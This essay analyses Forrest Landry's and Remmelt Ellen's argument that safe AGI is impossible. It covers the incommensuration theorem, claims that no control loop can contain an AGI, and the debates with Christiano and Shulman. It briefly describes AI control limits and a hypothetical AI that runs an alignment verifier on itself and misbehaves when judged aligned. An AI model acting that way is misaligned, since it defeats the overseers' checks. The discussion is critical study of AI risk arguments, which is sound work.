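# Forrest Landry's incommensuration theorem and the claim that safe AGI is impossible

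## What does Forrest Landry claim about AGI, and how have AI safety researchers received it?

The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), once it can sustain itself, will eventually make the Earth unlivable for humans and all other organic life. He holds that preventing this is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, whatever engineering methods people develop, and that the only safe course is never to build AGI. His claim is stronger than that of many researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, who think that controlling AGI is very hard and that nobody may manage it in time.

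Landry works outside the field and uses his own terminology. Researchers who know his argument mostly know it through Remmelt Ellen, a research coordinator at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out research projects. Ellen calls Landry his mentor and once said of their roles, "I'm the bridge-builder, Forrest is the theorist." He has explained Landry's argument mostly on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place, and on the forum of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which has funded a good deal of AI safety work.

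### What "AGI" and "safe" mean here

Ellen defines AGI as self-sufficient learning machinery: connected artificial components that adjust themselves to outcomes across many domains, and that operate, maintain and produce their own parts without human labour. Self-sufficiency matters most in this definition, so the AGI that Landry and Ellen describe is closer to an ecosystem than to a mind. A language model that outdid every expert at desk work would not be AGI as long as people still mined the ore, made the chips and repaired the power lines, but an economy that had automated all of those jobs would be, even if no single program in it seemed especially clever.

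Ellen counts AGI as "safe" only if the chance of it wiping out humanity is guaranteed to stay below some acceptable upper bound over the long term. In theory the long term is infinite, though he says that in practice it means decades to centuries. Even an unintended and unmonitored side effect counts as a failure if it destroys the conditions that human bodies need.

This is a much stricter requirement than alignment at launch, which means that an AGI's goals suit humans on the day it starts running. Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) explains the difference. On the usual view, four things have to go well: developers need a reliable way to give a system its goals, they need a way to choose acceptable goals, those goals must suit humanity and not only the developers, and people must use the safe systems instead of reckless ones. Landry's argument adds a fifth requirement,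 that a system which starts out safe must stay safe at scale and over the long term.

That standard is demanding. Suppose the yearly chance of an irreversible catastrophe is one in a thousand. The risk is about 10 per cent over a century and about 63 per cent over a thousand years. For the total to stay under a fixed bound forever, the yearly risk has to keep shrinking quickly enough. Nuclear arsenals would probably fail this test too. A proof that AGI cannot meet the standard would therefore show less than it seems to, since a machine that is not safe forever might still be safe for ten thousand years. To reach his conclusion, Landry needs to show that the harm is certain and that it comes soon enough for people to care.

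Landry's case has three parts. The first is the incommensuration theorem, a result in his own metaphysics, which states that perfect symmetry and perfect continuity, as he defines them, cannot both hold in any process of knowing. The second is an argument that no control system in or connected to an AGI can detect, model and correct enough of its effects to keep them within limits humans can survive. The third, substrate-needs convergence (SNC), is an evolutionary argument that selection favours whatever components bring about the conditions machinery needs, and that those conditions are lethal to organic life. The control argument alone, if it succeeded, would show only that nobody can guarantee safety, so Landry's claim that extinction is certain depends on SNC.

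### How the argument reached the field

Landry sets out his metaphysics in a 517-page book, *An Immanent Metaphysics*. His writings on AI are essays and dialogues. One essay likens his method to Galois theory, the branch of algebra that explains why no general formula solves fifth-degree equations. One dialogue, *No People as Pets*, argues that attempts to align AGI from outside must fail.

By his own account, Ellen was slow to be persuaded. He read a draft of Landry's, disliked its ambiguous prose and its confidence, and set it aside until a mutual contact pressed him to summarise it. In a three-hour call, some of Landry's answers made sense to him, while others "slid past like a word salad". He came to think that the definitions were coherent and that his own unfamiliarity had been the obstacle. He then wrote seven summaries, but reported that even patient readers needed a lot of one-on-one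 explanation to follow each one.

Ellen began posting on the subject in 2022, and the argument became easier to find in 2023. Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* (2023), a lay summary of *No People as Pets*, presents lasting external alignment as "strictly impossible". Landry discussed his AI writings at length on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*). Ellen's main explainer, also published in 2023, gives the definitions above and outlines SNC, but leaves out the formal reasoning to keep the post brief.

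Petillo's 2024 post reduced SNC to nine steps. Ellen helped edit it, so it is a fair guide to what the argument's defenders mean. Petillo took no position on whether the argument is true and aimed only to show that it is plausible, but noted that some people working on it consider it provable. The post grew into a sequence, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, for readers who think of AI risk mainly as a superintelligent agent with the wrong goals. A later instalment, *The Robot, the Puppet Master, and the Psychohistorian*, challenges the picture of AGI as a very smart robot.

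Protesters also took up the argument. Stop AI, a non-violent civil resistance group, wants governments to ban AGI development permanently, for reasons that include extinction and mass job loss. In October 2024, Remmelt Ellen wrote *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* "as an organiser" to explain the group's sit-in, planned for 21 October at OpenAI's gate. The post cited polls in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AGI at 14 to 30 per cent, then argued for a figure above 99 per cent. EA Forum readers voted it down, and Ellen's profile there later listed it at minus 19 points with 28 comments. The profile also included a note that he no longer belonged to EA because of what he saw as its overreaches.

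Even sympathetic readers disliked the 99 per cent figure. One commenter pointed out that supporters of PauseAI, a more moderate campaign, would now have to say that they broadly agreed with Stop AI but did not think extinction was certain. Petillo thought that the argument for the figure took up far too much of the post, and that a link to a fuller case would have been better. The complaint has some force, because someone who accepts the experts' 14 per cent already has reason enough to want a ban on AGI, whether or not Landry is right.

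Stop AI has since become better known than the philosophy. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compared its methods with those of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and in August International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported the jailing of Wynd Kaufmyn, who had locked OpenAI's doors in protest. Neither event bears on the theorem or SNC. Forum discussion was quieter. In January 2025 Ellen asked EA Forum readers what they meant by saying that alignment is "solvable in principle", and two months later the question had one comment.

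### Crankery, proof and the burden of explanation

The best-known verdict on Landry's work is a comment by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, under one of Ellen's early LessWrong posts. Christiano said he had read the work only lightly and did not intend to go deeper. He concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". He added that this might reflect a blind spot among scientists, and that the next step was probably to explain the argument more clearly.

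Christiano had read the Galois theory essay, in which Landry writes that it is "100% possible to know" that aligning AGI is "100% impossible". He objected partly to the essay's manner, since it expressed certainty, left the term "IM triple" undefined, and mentioned "our proof" without including a proof or pointing to one. These are reasons for a busy person to stop reading, but they are weak evidence about whether the conclusion is true.

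The essay appeals to the halting problem and Rice's theorem, results in computer science which show that no general procedure can settle certain questions about what programs do. Christiano saw no mathematics connecting these results to AGI and called them "at best an allegory". He also observed that having a child changes the world in unpredictable ways, just as building an AI does, yet people find acceptable ways to have children. Anyone who argues from unpredictability that safe AGI is impossible therefore has to explain why the same reasoning would not rule out acceptable ways to have children.

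Ellen replied that machinery, unlike a child, needs conditions humans cannot survive, such as extreme temperatures, toxic chemicals, and little oxygen or water. This answer is relevant, but in giving it Ellen in effect concedes that limits on prediction are not enough to establish Landry's conclusion of human extinction, and that the argument also depends heavily on the conflict between what humans and machines physically need.

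Landry also replied, through Ellen, that we do know perpetual motion to be impossible, because the conservation of energy rules it out, so certainty is not cranky in itself. Christiano agreed that in that case the "100%" would be a forgivable exaggeration. But the conservation of energy is a well-tested law, and Landry did not offer a comparable one for AGI. Landry also said that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, would not survive the "sniff test" of a modern forum. That may well be true, but Gödel published his proof in 1931, and readers could check its steps. Landry added that he had chosen the provocative wording on purpose, to filter out readers who care more about social signals than about reasoning. This probably did not help, because such wording filters out careful sceptics too.

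Ellen's charge of a double standard is a better argument. Christiano had once written that it "feels" to him as if it should be possible to avoid egregious misalignment, and the community didn't ask him for a proof. Another commenter spoke of an isolated demand for rigour. They have a point, since nobody has proved AGI can be kept safe either. But it seems reasonable to ask more of Landry, who claimed certainty, than of Christiano, who presented his view as a hunch. Ellen also suspected that safety researchers are too invested in their work to read an impossibility argument fairly. A commenter who was otherwise trying to help Landry replied that Christiano often says how useful hard evidence against a current approach would be, and that he would probably be delighted by a correct proof.

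The dispute resumed under the Stop AI post. A critic accused Ellen of promoting crankery and of claiming a full mathematical proof built on Gödel, Galois and Rice. Ellen denied ever claiming a mathematical proof. He said that Landry reasons in his own formal analytic notation, and that the comparisons with Gödel and Galois are a teaching aid for people who already know those results. Ellen also responded to the charge that Landry formats his essays like poems, explaining that the short lines separate the parts of a claim so that readers can parse them. The critic conceded that superficial observations cannot show a work to be worthless.

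The critic also complained that understanding Landry on his own terms would require mastering the 517-page book, which uses "proof", "theorem", "axiom" and even "omniscient" in nonstandard senses. The critic had scanned a 134-page version without making sense of it, and had read about 50 pages of Landry's articles, which seemed reasonably coherent but oddly worded and far too confident. The critic argued that anyone who wants to establish a scientific fact is responsible for communicating it in a clear and standard way, because pseudoscience so often consists of something inscrutable followed by a conclusion that nobody can refute.

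Ellen accepted part of this. He said such reactions had led him and Landry to replace the word "proof" with "formal reasoning", and he agreed that insisting on Landry's own notation and concepts would have been a red flag. The new wording describes the argument's form more accurately but doesn't make the reasoning easier to check. The critics were only partly responsible for the misunderstanding, since Landry had used the phrase "our proof" and Ellen had written of a "safety impossibility theorem".

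Both sides appealed to other people's judgement. Ellen pointed out that Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute (a centre for research on complex systems) and a self-described sceptic of metaphysics, had read Landry's book and found it worth a three-part interview. Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for his work on existential risk, had spent six hours discussing the argument and was working with Landry on a mathematical model of part of it, the hashiness model. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $170,000 for Landry's formal work. Ellen asked why Sandberg would work with Landry if Landry were a crank. This is decent evidence that Landry deserves a hearing, but it is no better evidence that his argument is sound than Christiano's dismissal is that it is unsound. Ellen had himself objected to judging the argument by the standing of the people who reject it. Sandberg had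 also, by his own description, examined the part about insufficient control, so his endorsement doesn't extend to the metaphysics or the evolutionary argument. The critic expected a joint paper by Landry and Sandberg to prove something of only slight relevance to AI, but did not expect it to be crankery.

In another thread, a researcher put the odds that Landry's writing was crankery at over 90 per cent, while admitting to not understanding it. Ellen asked about the remaining few per cent. If alignment is impossible, learning this early would change what the whole field should do, and a small chance of that could justify paying someone to check. This is a sound argument for funding a review, but not for believing Landry's conclusion before the review is done.

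Readers commenting on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* agreed that the argument depends on its fifth step, that an AGI needs more control to preserve its goals than any system can have. Petillo had written that proving this was beyond the scope of the post, so one reader asked for a link to the proof. Ellen warned that his answer would sound unsatisfying. He asked whether the reader would recognise a proof in an unfamiliar analytic language, and said people had to grasp the shape of the argument before its formalisation could be useful to them. He also listed what one would need to examine: how the components change, which of their effects selection acts on, and which effects control can reach. These are sensible topics to investigate, but the reply did not prove the step.

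Ellen also answers that people who want to build a technology that could kill everyone should have to prove it is safe, and that outsiders should not have to prove it is deadly. There is a strong case for using this rule to decide whether to build AGI, and the rule does not depend on Landry's argument. But it cannot support the claim that safe AGI is impossible, because safe AGI could be achievable even if its builders failed to prove it safe. The burden of proving impossibility remains with Landry and Ellen.

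## What does the incommensuration theorem say, and does it bear on AGI?

The incommensuration theorem (ICT), part of what Landry calls immanent metaphysics, rules out any process of knowing that combines perfect symmetry with perfect continuity. Symmetry is roughly constancy, as when a shape looks the same after it is flipped over, or the amount of matter stays the same from one day to the next. Continuity is connectedness, meaning that one can move from one place to another in tiny steps without crossing a hard edge.

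Landry went through the derivation with Jim Rutt in 2021, and The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 128* gives it step by step. Landry uses "theorem" in his own sense, and most of his reasoning is in ordinary words. Near the end, though, he describes a small table that anyone can check, and the whole result follows from it.

### From comparison to four definitions

Landry begins with what happens when a person comes to know something, which is that information passes from the outside world to the self. He treats measurement, perception, communication and interaction as different names for this process, which he calls comparison. He argues that every comparison involves six concepts, the "intrinsics": sameness and difference, content and context, subject and object.

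The intrinsics come in pairs, and Landry's claim that neither member of a pair can occur alone is reasonable enough. He illustrates content and context with a painting in a museum. The picture inside the frame is the content, and the wall, the room and even the viewer's state of mind are the context. No painting exists without some surroundings. Context needs content too, since nobody could tell an empty universe from no universe. Similarly, a person with no notion of difference could have no notion of sameness.

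Landry also discusses at length what he calls "domains", all-enclosing contexts such as the universe. He thinks understanding the universe would require understanding creation, existence and interaction. Rutt said he had only "a fuzzy idea" of this part, but Landry offers it as motivation and the derivation doesn't depend on it. It helps explain the "IM triple" that puzzled Christiano, by which Landry seems to mean a set of three concepts that are distinct, inseparable and non-interchangeable, like perceiver, perceived and perceiving.

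Next he defines four concepts by asking whether the content and the context stay the same.

| | Same content | Different content |
|---|---|---|
| **Same context** | Continuity | Discontinuity |
| **Different context** | Symmetry | Asymmetry |

A law of nature is a symmetry in this sense, because the same pattern holds here and in a distant galaxy. Landry's example of continuity is a curve on a graph, where a tiny step along the x-axis doesn't make the line leap up the y-axis. Discontinuity is the opposite, where the content changes although the context does not. He never defines asymmetry in the interview, but the only combination left is different content in a different context, which reads naturally as the failure of symmetry. None of the four definitions mentions subject or object, although Landry calls all six intrinsics necessary for them.

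### The table of pairings

Landry then asks which of these concepts can hold together when somebody comes to know something. He turns his principle that sameness never occurs without difference into a counting rule: add up the samenesses and differences in two definitions, and reject the pair if they don't match. He describes a table with sixteen entries, four concepts against four. Since order makes no difference, that comes to ten pairs. Four of them join a concept to itself, which Landry thinks yields nothing new. The other six are these:

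| Pair | Content | Context | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and discontinuity | same, different | different, same | Yes |
| Continuity and asymmetry | same, different | same, different | Yes |
| Symmetry and continuity | same, same | different, same | No |
| Symmetry and asymmetry | same, different | different, different | No |
| Continuity and discontinuity | same, different | same, same | No |
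| Discontinuity and asymmetry | different, different | same, different | No |

Symmetry can be combined with discontinuity, and continuity with asymmetry, because only these two pairs have one sameness and one difference in content and one of each in context. Symmetry and continuity cannot be combined, because both involve sameness of content.

Landry takes the two surviving pairs to be two sides of knowledge. Continuity and asymmetry describe the process of knowing as a person experiences it, since the person remains the same from one moment to the next and time runs only one way. Symmetry and discontinuity describe the finished knowledge, such as laws and equations, which people write in separate symbols and expect to hold everywhere. He also places electrons on this side, because they are distinct things with the same properties, and he connects this side with "the digital world". The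 theorem gets its name from his claim that the two sides are incommensurate.

The calculation is correct and very simple. Each definition is one corner of the two-by-two grid, and the rule requires partners to differ in both content and context, so each corner can pair only with the one diagonally opposite. Any two yes-or-no properties would produce the same pattern, so the result depends entirely on the rule.

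Landry words the rule too loosely for his result. If only the totals count, symmetry paired with itself also balances, and so does discontinuity paired with itself, because each pair has two samenesses and two differences. He has to exclude these self-pairings or require content and context to balance separately.

A more serious problem is that Landry's reasons don't support his rule. If nobody can have sameness without difference, then every act of knowing must include at least one of each. Eight of the ten pairs meet that condition, including symmetry with continuity, which meets it because the contexts differ. Only continuity with itself and asymmetry with itself fail. Landry's result requires equal numbers of samenesses and differences, which is a much stronger condition and doesn't follow from needing at least one of each.

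It is also unclear why the rule should apply to pairs of definitions. Symmetry alone already contains a sameness and a difference. Combining all four concepts instead of two balances the samenesses and differences exactly, in both content and context, with symmetry and continuity both present. Landry could answer that perfect symmetry leaves no room for asymmetry. That is fair, but the answer relies on the word "perfect" and no longer on the count of samenesses and differences. He would still need to show that every act of knowing combines exactly two of the four concepts in equal measure, which he assumes without argument in the interview.

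### Circles, staircases and the word "perfect"

Landry holds that his definitions fit the way people use these words in mathematics, physics and every other field, and he treats the fit as a kind of empirical confirmation. Physicists, however, speak of continuous symmetries all the time. A circle looks the same after a turn through any angle, however small, so it has symmetry and its rotations form a continuum. (A square has only a discrete symmetry, since it needs a full quarter turn.)

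Continuous symmetries are central to physics. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that each continuous symmetry of a system's action, the quantity from which physicists derive its equations of motion, implies a conservation law. The laws of physics stay the same when one shifts the clock by any amount, and conservation of energy follows from this continuous symmetry. This is awkward for Landry, who uses conservation as a leading example of symmetry and appealed to it in his exchange with Christiano as something people can know for certain.

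The table also rules out discontinuity with asymmetry, but that combination is just as ordinary. A staircase whose steps all have different heights has sudden jumps and no repeating pattern.

The definition of continuity as "same content, same context" is too broad, because every function, whether smooth or full of jumps, gives the same output for the same input. A function is continuous if its outputs can be kept as close together as desired by keeping its inputs close enough. This requires a notion of closeness, which sameness and difference alone do not provide.

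A defender can reply that these examples don't apply, because Landry means only "perfected" symmetry and continuity. He explains the phrase by asking whether one can really know something and also know everything about it. On this reading, the circle is not a counterexample, because "continuous" describes a set of rotations in that example, while the theorem is about an observer's relation to the world.

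The reply probably saves the theorem from circularity, but Landry can then no longer claim that his definitions match ordinary usage, so he loses that usage as confirmation. The word "perfect" also plays no part in the table, because the table has no degrees. The theorem is then roughly the claim that nobody can know everything about anything, which most people would accept without a theorem.

### Bell's theorem and Gödel's theorem

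Landry thinks the ICT explains well-known limits on knowledge in physics. He says that physics since Newton has "access control" limits. In relativity, signals from some regions of space and time cannot reach an observer here and now, and in quantum mechanics, measuring a particle's position precisely reduces the information available about its momentum. Rutt found this the most interesting part of the work. It is a helpful way to describe the physics, though physicists established both limits without the ICT.

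Landry's boldest claim about physics is that Bell's theorem is a special case of the ICT. In 1964 John Bell showed that no theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics if its particles carry hidden properties and nothing at one place instantly affects another. Landry equates lawfulness with symmetry, and equates locality, the absence of such instant effects, with continuity. If those pairings hold, the ICT forbids having both lawfulness and locality.

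Rutt, whose hobbies include the interpretation of quantum mechanics, objected on The Jim Rutt Show that this overstates Bell's result. Bell excluded local hidden-variable theories, but he did not force a choice between causality and locality. Two interpretations keep both. In many-worlds, the universe branches at every quantum event, and every possible outcome happens in some branch. In superdeterminism, everything is determined, including the experimenters' choices. Rutt said that if the ICT excluded these interpretations, it would do what physicists had failed to do in almost a century, and he wanted a philosophically minded physicist to look into it.

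Landry answered by dividing the interpretations into two groups. Some, such as the standard Copenhagen interpretation, include genuine randomness, subjectivity and an arrow of time. The others, including many-worlds, have none of the three. Many-worlds describes everything from outside, with no observer and no flow of information, so Landry asks how anyone could have come to know it by observation. He adds that even if physics were nothing but mathematics, Gödel's theorem would leave gaps in it. Many-worlds would then be incomplete, because there would have to be further universes, unmeasurable and cut off from ours, that it does not describe.

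Landry's question about observation doesn't answer Rutt's objection, though philosophers of physics do argue about how evidence works in a branching universe. Rutt had offered many-worlds as a theory with both locality and causality, and Landry replied that it is unsatisfactory for other reasons, without showing that it lacks either. He did not discuss superdeterminism separately. His division also leaves out spontaneous-collapse theories, which have randomness and a direction in time but give observers no special role. Nothing about extra physical universes follows from Gödel's theorem, which yields statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove.

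Landry makes a parallel claim about Gödel. He equates consistency with symmetry, because no statement in a consistent system is true in one place and false in another. He equates completeness with continuity, because one could reach every truth in a complete system from the axioms. The ICT would then rule out a system that is both consistent and complete, by a proof that Landry considers "vastly simpler" than Gödel's.

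Some systems, however, are both consistent and complete. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger proved that this is true of Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. He also proved that it is decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can settle any statement in it. Gödel's theorem allows for such cases because it applies only to systems with enough arithmetic to encode statements about their own proofs. Landry's table has no such condition, so if it showed that consistency and completeness exclude each other, it would also show that Presburger arithmetic can't have both. Ellen's 2023 explainer *The Control Problem* makes a similar mistake when it lists axiomatic systems that are "consistent, complete, and decidable" among the goals that turned out to be impossible.

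Landry could reply that Presburger arithmetic isn't complete in his sense, because he describes completeness as taking in the whole of mathematical knowledge. But Gödel's theorem uses the standard sense in logic, in which a system is complete if it proves or disproves every statement in its own language. Adopting Landry's broader sense would remove the counterexample, but Gödel's theorem would then no longer be a special case of the ICT.

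### Is there a route from the theorem to AGI?

Even if the theorem were true, it would still need some connection to AGI, and Landry and Ellen have done little to supply one. The Ronin Institute's *Updates to Landry's Work on Metaphysics*, a notice of a rewritten dialogue on the ICT, recommends the dialogue for the failure to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, the hard problem of consciousness, and the generalisation of Bell and Gödel, but not for AI.

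The forum presentations do not rely on the theorem either. Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues from the chemistry of silicon and carbon, from how little humans could offer machines in trade, and from Rice's theorem. *The Control Problem* argues from limits on detecting, modelling, simulating, comparing and correcting effects. One item in its list of impossible goals resembles the ICT, contrasting the "symmetry" of relativity with the "continuous" probabilities of quantum mechanics, but Ellen derives nothing about AGI from the contrast. He describes the comparison with Gödel as a teaching device.

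Landry comes closer in the Galois theory essay. In the passages Christiano quoted, he asserts hard limits on what any model can predict. He then assigns physics to the first person and mathematics to the third, much as the ICT separates living knowledge from finished knowledge. An argument deriving the limits from the theorem could start from that distinction, but he doesn't give one in the quoted passages.

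Landry also used symmetry in his answer to Christiano, to defend his claim to certainty. He wrote that every valid step in a proof is a symmetry, like a mirror reflection, and has an inverse that leads back. This is logically wrong, because one can conclude "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", but not the reverse. Even if he were right, the point would be about how sure people can be of a proof, and would not settle whether anyone can control an AGI.

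A charitable reader can still reconstruct an argument linking the theorem to AGI, though neither Landry nor Ellen has published it in this form. An AGI's control system runs on digital hardware and stores general rules in separate symbols, so it falls on the side of symmetry and discontinuity, where Landry puts the digital world. The surroundings it has to control change continuously and irreversibly. If the ICT holds, no digital description can capture such a world completely, so the control system will always miss something, and what it misses might one day kill people. Some of the questions in *The Control Problem* fit this reading, such as how much information a machine loses when it compresses its sensor data, and whether it can compare concrete effects with abstract values at all.

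The weak point is the step from "incomplete" to "unsafe". A digital thermostat keeps a room within a degree or so of its setting without measuring individual air molecules. It needs only a rough temperature reading and a way to correct errors. Discrete records can also be more complete than the argument implies. The sampling theorem, which underlies digital audio, shows that engineers can reconstruct a continuous signal exactly from samples if it contains no frequencies above a known limit and they sample at more than twice that limit. Storing the samples as digits adds rounding errors, but using more digits can make these as small as needed.

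So getting from the ICT to the claim that safe AGI is impossible would require a further argument that the missing information concerns things humans need to survive, that the resulting errors grow faster than the system can correct them, and that no margin of safety is wide enough to absorb them. Those are questions about control engineering and the physical world, and the ICT contains no numbers that would help answer them.

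An argument linking the theorem to AGI would also face Christiano's objection about having children. Landry means the theorem to cover all knowing, so it limits a parent or a nuclear plant engineer as much as a machine.

For these reasons, the ICT would not establish that safe AGI is impossible, even if it were true. The arguments about control and evolution do not use it as a premise, so a reader who finds its metaphysics unconvincing or unreadable still has to assess them separately.

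## Why would no control system be able to keep an AGI safe?

Landry and Ellen use the word "uncontainability" for the second part of their case, the claim that no control system can keep an AGI safe. The argument has five steps:

1. Every way of keeping an AGI aligned is a form of error correction, because something has to notice when the AGI's effects become harmful and bring them back within bounds.
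2. Error correction needs a control loop, a process that detects effects, models and evaluates them against a standard, and corrects those that depart from it.
3. The loop can detect, model and correct only some of the AGI's effects.
4. As the AGI grows, its possible effects multiply faster than the loop's capacity, so the share under control shrinks.
5. Some harmful effects therefore always escape.

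Ellen writes in his 2023 explainer that every method of control is incomplete, and that what matters is whether the control an AGI can have exceeds the control it needs. That is the right comparison, but the argument covers how much control is possible in much more depth than how much is needed.

### Does alignment need a control loop?

Landry thinks the first step is beyond dispute, and told Ellen that anyone who rejects it must supply a coherent counterexample. One commenter on Ellen's explainer, who works on formal alignment, tried to supply one. Formal alignment aims to write down a goal in full mathematical detail and build an AI that pursues it. Such an AI would want the right outcome from the start, so nobody would have to correct it into behaving well. In the "one-shot" version, the AI takes a single action, probably designing a successor with enough error correction to stay uncorrupted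 until the heat death of the universe. If the successor noticed that machinery was making the Earth unlivable, it would choose a different policy.

Ellen answered that a well-specified goal does not guarantee good effects. He said the machinery acts in surroundings more complex than itself, so its internal model will drift from events unless it keeps measuring and correcting. He compared the commenter's insistence on a robust design to claiming that one can divide by zero, and said the burden of proof lay with the commenter.

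Ellen is right that the commenter's successor would be running a control loop, since it would watch the world and steer it. But this does little to weaken the commenter's position, because a loop run by a capable AI with a good goal might work well enough. The commenter didn't show how to build such a loop, and Ellen didn't show that it must fail, so the dispute depends on the third and fourth steps.

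### How much does a controller have to track?

Ellen says the losses at the five stages of control, from detecting effects to correcting them, compound. If every stage handled 90 per cent of the effects that reached it, the system would correct only about 59 per cent of all effects.

A control loop runs repeatedly, however. If it missed a new random 41 per cent of errors on each round, an error would survive ten rounds only about once in 7,500 cases. The losses are serious only when the loop misses the same effects every time, for example because no sensor registers them. This happened with chlorofluorocarbons, which industry sold for about four decades before chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. People then corrected the error, though slowly, whereas Landry's argument requires blind spots that nobody finds in time.

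The fourth step rests on Ellen's claim that more intelligence requires more information-processing components, and that the ways those components can interact with each other and their surroundings multiply faster than the components do. He gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the idea. A system of n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs that could interact. Suppose its controller can track 10n of them.

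| Parts | Possible pairs | Pairs tracked | Share tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 100,000 | 0.2% |

Ellen expects the number of interactions to grow exponentially, which would follow from counting every possible group of parts, not only pairs. Real machines should have fewer interactions than either count suggests, because engineers isolate components so that most never affect each other.

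The bigger problem is that the share tracked is a poor measure of safety. A thermostat can ignore a room's 10²⁷ or so air molecules because their motions average out and the people in the room care only about the temperature. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) reaches a related conclusion formally. Overseers who can sample only some of the very large range of situations an AI faces will miss rare ones with very bad outcomes. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the safety-critical parts and giving up on uniform coverage.

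Ellen also cites the law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics that comes closer to what he needs. Suppose a system faces 1,000 possible disturbances, its controller has 10 possible responses, and under any one response each disturbance leads to a different outcome. Then the controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 100. This limits control, but all 100 outcomes might be harmless.

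Ellen would presumably respond to the thermostat example by pointing to chaos. He argues that small side effects don't always average out, because nonlinear processes can amplify them into large ones. But a chaotic system can be unpredictable in detail and still stay within limits. For example, nobody can forecast London's weather in detail a month ahead, yet a forecaster can be confident that the city won't reach 80 °C next month, and a builder can design a house for any weather it is likely to have.

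Landry's side gave a better reply when a critic pointed out that engineers use backups to run complicated systems with very low failure rates. The reply cited Boeing, which had a panel blow off one of its aircraft in flight in January 2024, although the company and its regulator both had procedures to prevent this and controls had already been tightened after two fatal crashes. On this account, control fails where nobody thought to look, because every model leaves things out and somebody has to decide what is safe to leave out. Adding another layer of control doesn't make that decision more certain to be right. An AGI would also keep learning and changing, so the number of unknown factors would not fall with experience as it does for an aircraft.

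This is a good argument against anyone who promises perfect safety, but it is weaker support for the claim that control must fail badly, since commercial flying became very safe through this kind of imperfect correction. But investigators learned much of what they know from crashes, and nobody could learn from human extinction. Ellen adds that today's factories stay tolerable for humans partly because they need living workers and suppliers. A self-sufficient AGI would not need them, so its control system would be the only safeguard.

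### Could error-correcting codes preserve a directive for aeons?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI and the far future, considered self-replicating space probes that spread as fast as possible before turning to producing welfare. He estimated that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to a probe's stored information. He expected harmful mutations to be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things, because digital copies can be compared and repaired.

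The arithmetic of error correction supports him. Suppose a probe keeps three copies of each bit, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two copies flip, which happens about three times in a trillion. With nine copies, the chance falls to roughly one in 10²⁸. The calculation assumes the errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a fault that hits every copy at once.

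Ellen objected that the scheme could not work for an AGI, which learns new code from its surroundings. He thought a probe adaptable enough to found civilisations could not also keep checking its new code against the original. Shulman replied that Ellen was overstating the role of the codes. The codes keep the same programs available for aeons, he said, and those programs can go on evaluating later changes. He agreed that the codes don't cover every change that learning could produce, but said learned changes might preserve good properties, or terrible ones, for other reasons. Ellen asked him to explain those reasons and took the question to Landry.

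Landry described the plan as "optimise X until condition Z, then carry out directive Q", and made three objections. First, nothing guarantees that Q will persist through the long period of optimising X. Second, nothing guarantees that the probes can reliably detect Z, or that Z will ever occur. Third, Q is tiny compared with everything the probes do in pursuit of X, so it is too weak to redirect them. Landry compared Q to one person in an auditorium trying to command 100,000 shouting people. He argued that a version of Q detailed enough to work would not be small, and that optimisation for X would strip it out.

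The first objection is weak if it is about storing Q, since copying and repair can preserve a text almost indefinitely. It is much stronger if it is about Q's influence, because a system could store Q perfectly and learn to ignore it. The second depends on the choice of Z, since some conditions, such as the passing of a billion years, are easy to detect. The third is mistaken because a small part can control a large system. An emergency stop button, for example, can halt a factory's whole production line if the engineers connected every machine to it. Landry is right that "produce welfare" is far harder to specify than "stop", but Shulman had allowed for this by suggesting that the probes' directive might simply be to obey later orders.

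The two also disagreed about interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. Ellen said it cannot contribute to long-term safety. Shulman called it "prima facie absurd" to think that catching an AI in a plot against humanity would not help avert the danger. He added that people could then work more safely with capable AIs on further protections and would have evidence to show sceptics. Ellen replied that a doomsday device with some of its lethal mechanisms removed is still lethal. That reply is persuasive only to someone who already accepts that the remaining mechanisms are certain to kill, since otherwise removing one serious danger lowers the total risk.

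### What does Rice's theorem rule out?

Landry's best-known mathematical support is Rice's theorem. On The Jim Rutt Show, he introduced it by imagining a message from an alien civilisation. People would want to know whether the message could harm them before they read it, much as a virus scanner checks a document for malicious code. Landry said no algorithm can determine this for every possible message, and concluded that, even in principle, no one can predict what an AI will do.

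Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the intuition by imagining a perfect alignment verifier. An adversary could write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned", and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned". The verdict would be wrong either way, so a perfect verifier cannot exist.

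The theorem rules out a method that can check every program, but it doesn't make any particular program impossible to check. A program that only prints "hello" will never print "goodbye", and engineers have proved much harder things about real software, including that the core of the seL4 operating system behaves as its specification requires. Designers can reject any AI they can't verify and look for one they can, so they don't need a verifier that handles every possible AI.

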